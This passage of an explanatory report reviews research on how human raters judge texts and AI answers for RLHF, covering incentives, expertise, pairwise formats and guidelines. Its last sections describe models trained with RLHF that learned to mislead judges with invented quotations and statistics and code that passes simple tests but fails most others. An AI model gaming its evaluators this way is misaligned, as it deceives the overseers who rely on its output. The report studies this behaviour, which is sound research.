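The Nairobi bonus rewarded correct answers, whereas raters paid per task earn more by working faster. A rater who earns about $15 an hour this way loses 25 cents for each extra minute of checking. If that minute improved the chance of a correct judgment by ten percentage points, an accuracy bonus would have to be $2.50 per correct judgment to make up for the lost pay. If it improved the chance by only one point, as the Nairobi correlation suggests, the bonus would have to be $25. By this rough estimate, a bonus of a few cents might not change how carefully people work.

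A flat fee doesn't penalize care in this way. The Nairobi students spent about as long on problems with no bonus as on those where they could earn a $1.30 bonus. They always did the no-bonus problems first, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the two bonuses, but it offers little evidence that a small accuracy bonus increases effort.

An accuracy bonus also needs a correct answer to check the rater's choice against. When experts disagree about that answer, the bonus would reward raters for agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key.

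Evaluators can also have a stake in the result itself. The Missouri students who might face an exam had a reason to care whether the arguments were good, even though nobody was going to score their opinions. Such a stake doesn't guarantee that people will judge on substance, since the investors in Hu and Ma's study had their fund's money at stake and still favored lively pitches. But Marsh and Ware's reanalysis of the Dr. Fox data suggests that an incentive to learn the material can limit the influence of delivery.

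A rater with no stake in the answer should therefore miss some errors that are easy to check, and a large enough reward for accuracy might lead the rater to catch them. The reward should help much less with errors the rater doesn't know how to find. There is good evidence that money has a limited effect on how well people solve difficult reasoning problems, at least for students working alone. Applying that finding to ratings of AI answers is an extrapolation, because Enke and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare texts and did not vary how polished a text was.

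### Having to justify a judgment

Many raters have to justify their choices to a supervisor or colleague, which psychologists call accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people expect to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. They then try to anticipate objections. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes earlier experiments in which this made people less overconfident and less attached to their first impressions.

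Tetlock and Boettger's own experiment shows how the same habit can backfire. They told students that someone called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his college grades. Some students also received irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Half of the students expected an interview about how they had used the information, while the rest were promised confidentiality.

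Without the irrelevant details, both groups predicted grades about 0.6 points above or below the average of 3.0. Adding the details shrank this difference to 0.32 points among students whose answers were confidential and to 0.11 among those who expected an interview. The interview group had read meaning into these details. One student took Robert's sports as a sign of high energy, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. A second task, on whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

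Accountability did make people respond more to useful information. When they were given Robert's study hours along with other good reasons to expect high or low grades, the interview group made more extreme predictions than the others. They used more of the information they had, but were no better at telling which parts mattered. Similarly, a rater who must write a paragraph defending each choice might notice a missing warning in a medical answer, but also give weight to a friendly opening they would otherwise have ignored.

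Tetlock thinks accountability helps most when people don't know what their audience wants. Vendors' checks often don't meet this condition, because raters can learn what the audience wants. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability can lead people to favor what is acceptable to those they answer to over what is objectively accurate.

It is therefore fairly safe to predict that accountability will move raters with little time or expertise toward what they know their checker wants. Whether this makes style more or less influential depends on how much the checker values style.

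### Brain scans in bad explanations

People need some knowledge of a subject to evaluate arguments about it. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes research in which people who could recall relevant information used it to criticize a message and hardly changed their opinions. People who could recall little appeared to rely more on external cues.

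In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations. They described psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others. Some versions also included the irrelevant neuroscience, which mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe.

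*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results for 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who were less satisfied with good explanations when they included it.

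A little training thus did not seem to protect the students, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Discover's *Critiquing a classic the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* notes that we know little about the novices. The Psychologist suggests that the main effect may have arisen because the extra text hid the circular reasoning. Readers would then have given less weight to substance because they missed the fault, without being impressed by the neuroscience.

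Later research has confirmed that the effect exists. According to Väth and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople. Several studies have also found that the added length doesn't fully explain the effect, although *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people tend to prefer longer explanations, and even ones that add an empty label. However, The Psychologist reports that an early finding about the persuasive power of brain pictures failed to replicate.

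Väth and colleagues ran their own preregistered online replication with 430 people, far fewer than the 1,000 they had wanted. Participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Their published estimates can be used to calculate how much an irrelevant neuroscience sentence changed ratings at each level of expertise. The figures are in log-odds, like the weights in the two-weight formula. On this scale, good explanations were rated about 0.7 higher than bad ones.

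| Highest qualification | People | Estimated effect of the neuroscience sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | +1.0 |
| High school diploma | 124 | +0.7 |
| University degree in general | 112 | +0.4 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | +0.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.2 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | −0.5 |

One irrelevant sentence helped as much as a real explanation among people with a high school diploma, but did some harm among neuroscience academics. The calculation assumes that the effect changes linearly with expertise, so the figures for individual rows are approximate.

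In this study, expertise changed the style weight but had no clear effect on the substance weight. The gap between ratings of good and bad explanations did not grow reliably with expertise, and some experienced academics gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing. Väth and colleagues cite a study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts rated good explanations 2.2 points higher than bad ones on average. That is about three times the gap in the Väth sample, so experts can be much better at telling good explanations from bad ones in some conditions.

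Expertise may also protect people only within their own field. Neuroscientists know that mentioning the frontal lobe explains little by itself, but they may have no such resistance to legal or financial jargon.

The task in one follow-up was close to ordinary preference labeling. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, participants who compared a good explanation directly with a bad one generally chose correctly, except when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience. A rater may face the same kind of choice between a plain, correct answer and a technical-sounding one that misses the point.

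### Silent videos of musicians

Experts can be swayed by appearances, even in their own field. Chia-Jung Tsay reported in 2013 that people could pick the winners of music competitions from silent videos of the finalists, but not from sound recordings. This was true of professional musicians as well as novices, although both groups said sound mattered most.

The result may be weaker evidence of bad judgment than it first appears. The competition's judges had also seen the musicians, so the "correct" answer may already have included the effect of appearance. The finalists were also presumably all very good. If two performances sound nearly the same, they differ little in substance, and even a small weight on style can decide the choice. Mehr, Scannell and Winner repeated the work in 2018, and their title describes the findings as "replicable effects with limited interpretability".

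Two correct answers from strong AI models can be close in quality, like two finalists, so an expert may choose between them on style without making a serious mistake. The neuroscience experiments are more relevant when one answer is clearly worse. They give good reason to expect that a timed generalist will credit technical-sounding material that adds nothing, since the effect has appeared in many experiments with laypeople and in written text. The amount of credit is harder to predict, because ratings in Väth and colleagues' study varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations.

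## Experiments on pairwise comparison and written guidelines

Response format and guidelines are the two rating conditions set by the task's design. A developer can decide whether raters see one answer or two and which qualities to tell them to reward, but cannot quickly give a generalist a neuroscientist's expertise.

### Prices for two music dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay for what they saw. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary offered more.

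Hsee found similar reversals with other goods. The table gives average offers from three of his experiments.

| Item | Offer when seen alone | Offer when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| CD player, better sound, holds 5 discs | $212 | $228 |
| CD player, worse sound, holds 20 discs | $256 | $204 |
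| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Students who see only one dictionary therefore rely mostly on the cover, while those who see both give more weight to the number of entries because they can tell that one has twice as many. The $4 gap between the dictionaries when seen alone was not statistically significant, but the change between seeing them alone and seeing them together was.

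People can judge an option without a side-by-side comparison if they know the range of typical values. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a second version of the CD player experiment. Students in the first version knew that a lower distortion figure meant better sound, but not whether 0.01% was good. Students in the second version also learned that figures on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

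Another of their experiments measured how much such knowledge matters. Students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. When they knew nothing about the range of scores, a score of 1,400 instead of 1,100 raised the average rating by 0.7 points. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the same difference raised it by 5.3 points. A rater who already knows what a good answer contains should therefore gain less from seeing a second answer than a rater who doesn't.

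The ice cream experiment comes from Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*. People who saw only one serving offered to pay more for an overfilled small cup than for an underfilled large one, although the large cup held more ice cream. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated Hsee's experiments and called the replication mostly successful. According to a SIPS conference summary, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the replication had 403 participants and found the preference for less in separate evaluation in every study, though the ice cream effect was less than half as large as in the original. The replication found weaker support for the preference for more when people saw both options, which is closer to what raters do.

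### What a rater can see with two answers on the screen

Pairwise comparison may help RLHF raters because a second answer can reveal what the first one lacks. A rater who reads a single reply about a medicine may not think of kidney disease. If the other reply warns about it, the rater can easily notice the omission and gives more weight to substance.

The same reasoning applies to length. A rater who reads a 300-word answer alone may not know whether it is long or short for the question, but can easily see that it is longer than a 150-word answer beside it. Length is therefore like the number of entries in the dictionary, while a spelling mistake or a rude opening is like the torn cover, which anyone can recognize without a comparison. If the evaluability hypothesis holds for AI answers, the side-by-side format should increase the weight raters give to length more than the weight they give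 to spelling or tone.

Comparison may also exaggerate differences that people would barely notice otherwise. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people often predict how happy an outcome will make them while comparing it with another, but later experience only one of the two. In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. In the first, people who compared an author selling 80 copies of a book with one selling 160 again overestimated how much the difference would affect happiness. The replication record for the 2004 paper lists the overall outcome as mixed.

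A chatbot's user normally sees one answer, just as the author in this experiment sees one sales figure. A rater who compares two answers may therefore give more weight to an extra section or a longer list than a user would. This extrapolates from predictions about happiness to judgments of text.

Whether pairwise comparison helps or harms depends largely on whether the rater can check the answers. In the dictionary experiment, the questionnaire listed the number of entries, and students knew that more was better. AI answers don't come with a count of their errors. If one reply gives a maximum dose of 40 mg and the other 80 mg, a rater can see that they disagree, but not which is right. A rater with enough time can look up the dose, and the comparison has helped by showing which sentence to check. A rater who can't look it up has only the visible differences to go on, such as length, layout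 and confidence.

Invented weights can illustrate this. Suppose one answer is correct but short and the other is wrong but long, and they differ by one unit in correctness and one unit in length. Suppose also that seeing the answers together doubles the style weight from 0.3 to 0.6.

- For a rater who can check, the comparison might also raise the substance weight from 0.4 to 1. The chance of favoring the correct answer then rises from 52% to 60%.
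- For a rater who can't check, the substance weight might stay at 0.1. The chance of favoring the correct answer then falls from 45% to 38%.

Something similar happened in the neuroscience experiments when people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one that mentioned the brain.

### The same people rating answers singly and in pairs

Developers often prefer pairwise choices because they expect them to be more reliable than scores. In a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 33 students from a graduate computer science course. The study used 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's 2022 data. In one task, the students saw one answer at a time and scored its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or declared no preference, and said how much better their choice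 was. The students did both tasks on the same material at different times, and two students judged each pair.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the pairwise judgments. When they converted the single scores into preferences, by assuming that a student prefers the answer with the higher score, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. They found no evidence that either format was more reliable.

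The two formats still produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by the same student's scores only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. That is about as often as two different students made the same direct choice (59%). Most mismatches involved a tie in one format. If a tie counts as matching any choice, the two judgments agreed in 88% of cases.

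The two formats also differed in which pairs the students disagreed about. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous if two students were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous cases from the two formats overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. However, the students did each task only once, and some people would change their answers if they repeated the same task a week later, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from format.

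The study also had no independent measure of which answer was better, and its instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. So we can't tell whether seeing two answers made the students more accurate or more responsive to length. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from essay marking or lecture ratings, because the same people may prefer a different answer when the format changes.

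Scores and choices agreed more closely in a larger dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had raters score two answers and then choose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference, while Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of 0.55 between formats. But Wang and colleagues' raters saw both answers while scoring and chose straight afterwards, so they could easily keep the two judgments consistent. Wang and colleagues also averaged several people's judgments, which removes some of the noise.

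Forced choice did bring out finer distinctions. Raters still preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. These preferences may reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, but they could equally come from style, which has more influence when two answers are close in substance.

### First and second place

People comparing two answers may favor the one they read first or the one they remember best. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute this difference to the quality of the answers rather than their order, because the answers shown first had also received higher scores when students saw them alone. Those first answers received a top score 23% of the time, compared with 16% for the others.

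In the HelpSteer2-Preference data the imbalance was reversed: raters preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer raters read last may have made a stronger impression. The second answers also had higher helpfulness scores, but raters gave those scores with both answers in view, so the scores can't rule out an effect of order, unlike the separate ratings in the other study.

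Even if order explains the whole imbalance, the effect is small. Among pairs with a winner, the second answer won about 53% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.13 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. Wang and colleagues contrast this with AI systems used as judges, for which earlier work found position biases of 25% to 75%.

Order is also easier to deal with than length. If a program randomly decides which answer comes first, good and bad answers benefit equally from their position. Position then adds noise to the labels but doesn't bias a reward model toward any kind of writing. Nobody can randomize length this way, because it is part of the answer.

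### Training raters to make fewer errors

Managers who rate employees make many of the same errors as people who rate texts, and industrial psychologists have spent decades trying to train these managers. One approach, rater error training, teaches people to avoid patterns that suggest careless rating. One such pattern is leniency, which means giving nearly everyone high marks. Another is halo, which means letting a general impression determine every mark, so that a likable employee also scores well on punctuality.

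Ratings with less leniency and halo are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose an employee deserves 4, 4 and 5 on three qualities. A trained manager who worries about halo might give 2, 3 and 5, marks that look more discriminating but are further from what the employee deserves. In a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, student raters given error training showed less leniency and halo than untrained ones but were less accurate.

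Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, therefore treated these errors and accuracy as separate outcomes. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most, by about 0.8 standard deviations. In this method, trainers define each quality, show examples of good, average and poor performance, and give trainees feedback on practice ratings, rather than listing errors to avoid. In 2012, Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated the analysis with many newer studies and found a smaller but still substantial improvement of about 0.5 standard deviations.

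For RLHF, this suggests that worked examples and feedback should help more than a warning such as "do not be influenced by length". A rater who hears only the warning may start to penalize long answers, including those that need to be long. But the researchers usually measured accuracy against ratings by experts who had studied the same performances. The training taught people to apply the experts' standard, which makes them more accurate only if the standard is sound. Training also can't supply the medical knowledge a rater needs to recognize a wrong dose.

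### Changing the question that raters answer

Researchers have also tried to change how people express preferences for RLHF. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports three studies with human participants. Its premise is that a learning algorithm relies on an assumed rule for how people turn what they want into choices. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm will infer the wrong preferences from their choices.

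Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, explain two such rules for judging short sequences of actions, such as part of a car journey. The partial-return rule adds up the rewards during the sequence. The regret rule measures how much worse each action was than the best one available, including later consequences. Someone using the first rule may favor a car that has covered more distance, while someone using the second may notice that it has taken a wrong turn.

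The 2025 studies tested three ways of making people's choices fit a rule assumed by an algorithm: showing participants the quantities in the rule, training them to follow it, and changing the wording of the question. All three had statistically significant effects. The wording of a question can therefore affect labels, as it did when Peer and Babad asked students whether they had learned anything from Dr. Fox. The researchers were trying to change how people turned their preferences into choices, not the preferences themselves. However, a rater could follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong about the facts.

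In an experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, priming people with different beliefs about an AI system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a small mistake would be disastrous. An instruction that mentions how capable a system is could therefore affect labels even if it doesn't tell raters how to choose.

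Both projects study choices between sequences of actions, so neither measures how much an instruction changes the weight raters give to length or correctness when judging a written answer. They do make it plausible that guidelines can change that weight.

### Scores, a forced choice and a written reason

Wang and colleagues published the rater guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, along with the data. They hired raters through Scale AI. A rater first scored each of two answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. Raters could not declare a tie, a rule meant to make them look harder for differences, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

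The guidelines list what matters in order of priority:

1. following the instructions in the prompt
2. correctness, with an internet search if the rater is unsure
3. formatting
4. clarity, with a penalty for unnecessary length

If two answers are tied in every other respect, the rater should prefer the shorter one.

Scoring correctness separately makes a rater consider it before choosing, and the written justification gives the developer something to check. The justifications average about 100 words, and almost all mention both answers. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons in them, and it labeled 61% as discussing correctness or completeness, 24% as discussing length, and only 6% as mentioning qualities such as friendliness, humor or persuasiveness. The researchers take the 6% figure as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked.

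That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The 6% excludes the 38% of justifications that discussed how well an answer was written and the 14% that discussed its structure, because Wang and colleagues counted these as close to the attributes they had asked about. The raters also knew from the guidelines which reasons were acceptable. Someone who preferred an answer because it was friendly could sincerely explain the choice by its clarity, or might not know what had caused the preference. The project had no comparison group that chose without scoring attributes or writing a reason, so we can't tell what difference these steps made.

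### When a rule replaces one bias with another

The rule favoring the shorter answer should reduce the advantage of padding. But raters apply it whenever they see no other difference, including when the longer answer contains a useful qualification that they failed to appreciate. Other parts of the guidelines favor length because they treat an incomplete answer as less correct. In one published example, two answers about photosynthesis are both correct, and the sample justification cites style, formatting and additional facts as reasons to prefer the longer one.

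Under the guidelines, raters should choose "much better" when only one answer is correct or when there are major differences in readability and formatting. In the training method that worked best for Wang and colleagues, a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A large difference in formatting can therefore influence the reward model as much as a difference in correctness.

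The guidelines put correctness first, so a wrong answer should not win because of its formatting. This works only if the rater notices the error. A rater who misses it will consider the answers equally correct and, as the guidelines instruct, move on to formatting.

Suppose the better formatted of two otherwise equal answers contains a subtle error, and each rater has a 10% chance of noticing it. Under the formatting rule, raters choose the correct answer only 10% of the time. If they tossed a coin whenever they saw no difference in correctness, they would choose it 55% of the time. The rule helps when the correct answer is the better formatted one, because raters who miss the error then choose correctly. So the rule's value depends on how often the correct answer is the better formatted one when raters miss an error.

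Agreement is misleading in this example. Two raters who follow the formatting rule agree 82% of the time, while two who toss coins agree about 50% of the time. A developer who compared the two sets of instructions by agreement would pick the formatting rule, even though it makes raters wrong far more often on these pairs. Paid essay markers can agree for a similar reason when their scoring guide tells them what to reward and ignore.

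A developer can also raise agreement by discarding labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the original weighted kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs on which even those were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843, and removing pairs with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. The filtering did not make any rater more accurate. It may have removed careless mistakes, but it may also have removed the judgment of the one rater who had looked up a fact that the others took on trust.

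In this case the filtering did seem to remove noise. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a designated winner, including correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7%. The score fell to 92.7% when they put back the pairs with widely differing judgments, and to 92.3% when they also used all the judgments of each pair. The gains are modest, but they are better evidence of accuracy than a high kappa because these raters did not produce RewardBench's labels.

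## Experiments with people who judge AI answers

Some researchers have applied the method of the lecture experiments to AI answers. They tell a model to sound confident or hesitant, plant errors in its text, or ask it questions with known answers, and then record what people accept. The most detailed of these experiments were done in 2023 and 2024 with models that are now far out of date, so they are better evidence about how people judge answers than about how often a current model is wrong.

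### Confident and hesitant answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions about how to write. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

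The judges were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for research, and they saw two answers at a time. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues describe no deadline, but they paid 60 pence per pair for marking errors, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. A typical judge therefore spent less than 2.8 minutes on each pair, which left little time to look things up.

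The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused to help.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
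| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The hesitant answers had the fewest factual errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they had the most. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found about one error in every four answers. Complex language made little difference to the crowdworkers, which fits the mixed results of the older experiments on difficult prose.

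The exact ratios are uncertain. The researchers checked about 60 answers in each style, so each of their rates depends on only about 6 to 15 errors. They also knew what the experiment was testing. The crowdworkers' figures are based on a majority vote of four judgments per answer, with a tie counting as half. If each worker independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, this method would record only about 22% of errors. Individual crowdworkers therefore probably caught more errors than the table shows, although the method was the same for every tone.

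Carelessness does not explain the missed errors well. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, and judges rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, although switching the prompt did not change the truth of its facts. Their bad impression of its relevance lowered their rating of its accuracy, much like the halo errors managers make when rating employees. A confident tone may likewise create a good impression that raises accuracy ratings.

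In this experiment, tone affected how many errors people noticed. Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because a good answer can come across as more assertive.

### Long answers with obvious mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Each was about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual errors or bad English. Judging them took no special knowledge, and the major errors were not subtle. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

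Wu and Aji recruited 377 American workers on MTurk who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. The workers saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose one or declared a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. This delay did not guarantee that they read both answers, because reading two 100-word answers takes about 48 seconds at 250 words a minute.

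Another 20 people judged 200 of the comparisons under the same instructions, spending about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji call them experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not because they knew the subjects of the questions.

The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Every answer type started at 1,000.

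| Type of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors higher than the short correct ones and about the same as correct answers with bad grammar, but experts did neither.

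Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, so we can convert them into the two weights. One unit of substance is the difference between a correct answer and one with major errors, when both are 100 words long. One unit of style is the difference between 100 words and 50, when both answers are correct. The crowdworkers then have a substance weight of 0.38 and a style weight of 0.70, and the experts have weights of 1.55 and 0.77. A short correct answer should therefore beat a long one with major errors about 42% of the time among crowdworkers and 69% among experts, counting a tie as half a win.

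By this measure, the crowdworkers resemble the hasty rater in the earlier example rather than the noisy one, so their indecision doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The experts' figures are rough, since some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. It is also unclear which group had the stronger preference for longer answers. Averaged over all six kinds of content, the experts' ratings favored the longer version by 154 points and the crowdworkers' by 92, but in Wu and Aji's own tally of choices, the experts had the weakest preference for length. Preferring the longer answer was not necessarily a mistake, because level of detail was one of the criteria.

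Wu and Aji then asked people to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as accurate as short correct ones (963). A separate question about accuracy, like the one in Nvidia's guidelines, may therefore not make raters check whether an answer is accurate.

The difference between the groups is hard to attribute to expertise, because people can doubt the coffee advice without having a master's degree. The experts may have read more carefully, or the recruitment process may have screened out careless people. The next experiment also used this kind of screening.

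### Trained judges with a deadline and a bonus

These two experiments used answers from models instructed to adopt a tone or make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing without anyone requesting it.

The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem, and a large set of tests determined whether the program worked. People then judged each model's output from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

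These judges differed greatly from the stereotypical crowdworker. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, including teachers, writers and editors, and gave each ten practice judgments. They kept 35 after dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept ten after removing those who cheated or were very careless.

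| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Materials | The passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument | The problem, the program, and a way to run tests on it |
| Format | Which answer is correct, and how confident the judge is | Whether the program is correct, and how confident the judge is |
| Pay for a correct verdict | $3 | $9 if fully confident, $4 if fairly confident |
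| Pay for a wrong verdict | $1.50 | $1 if fully confident, $2 if fairly confident |

At 20 judgments an hour, someone on the reading task would earn $60 an hour by always being right and $30 by always being wrong. Even $30 is twice the median wage in the 2025 union survey.

Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the model's accuracy could not affect it.

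| Task | Source of the training reward | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

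RLHF made the models hardly any more accurate, but judges approved of their output more often. After training with the first reward, judges in the reading test were wrong on 58.5% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the test, made more errors after RLHF, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Judges worked at least as hard on the model's answers after RLHF as on those from before it. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and tried slightly more tests.

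The judges' comments help explain why they accepted more wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or quoted evidence unrelated to their claims. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics sounded relevant. One judge explained a mistaken verdict by citing a statistic the model had made up.

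A fabricated quotation differs from the style that Hosking and colleagues and Wu and Aji varied, because it is a false claim about the passage, and a judge with enough time can find that the quotation isn't there. But it can work like a style feature, since it makes an answer look well supported whether or not the answer is right.

The programs passed the kind of check that judges were likely to make. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. One faulty program from the trained model passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The programs the model wrote after training were also more tangled, which made mistakes harder to find by reading.

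### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented their result as something standard RLHF can produce by accident. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the result was due in large part to errors in the training set-up.

In the reading task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Chandna and colleagues found that the training program cut the passages off so early that GPT-4o rated about 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. Under those conditions, a model can gain much more by learning to argue well than by learning to answer correctly.

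They repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they used Llama 3.1 but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text accounted for much of the difference. However, the repaired version also did not show the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell.

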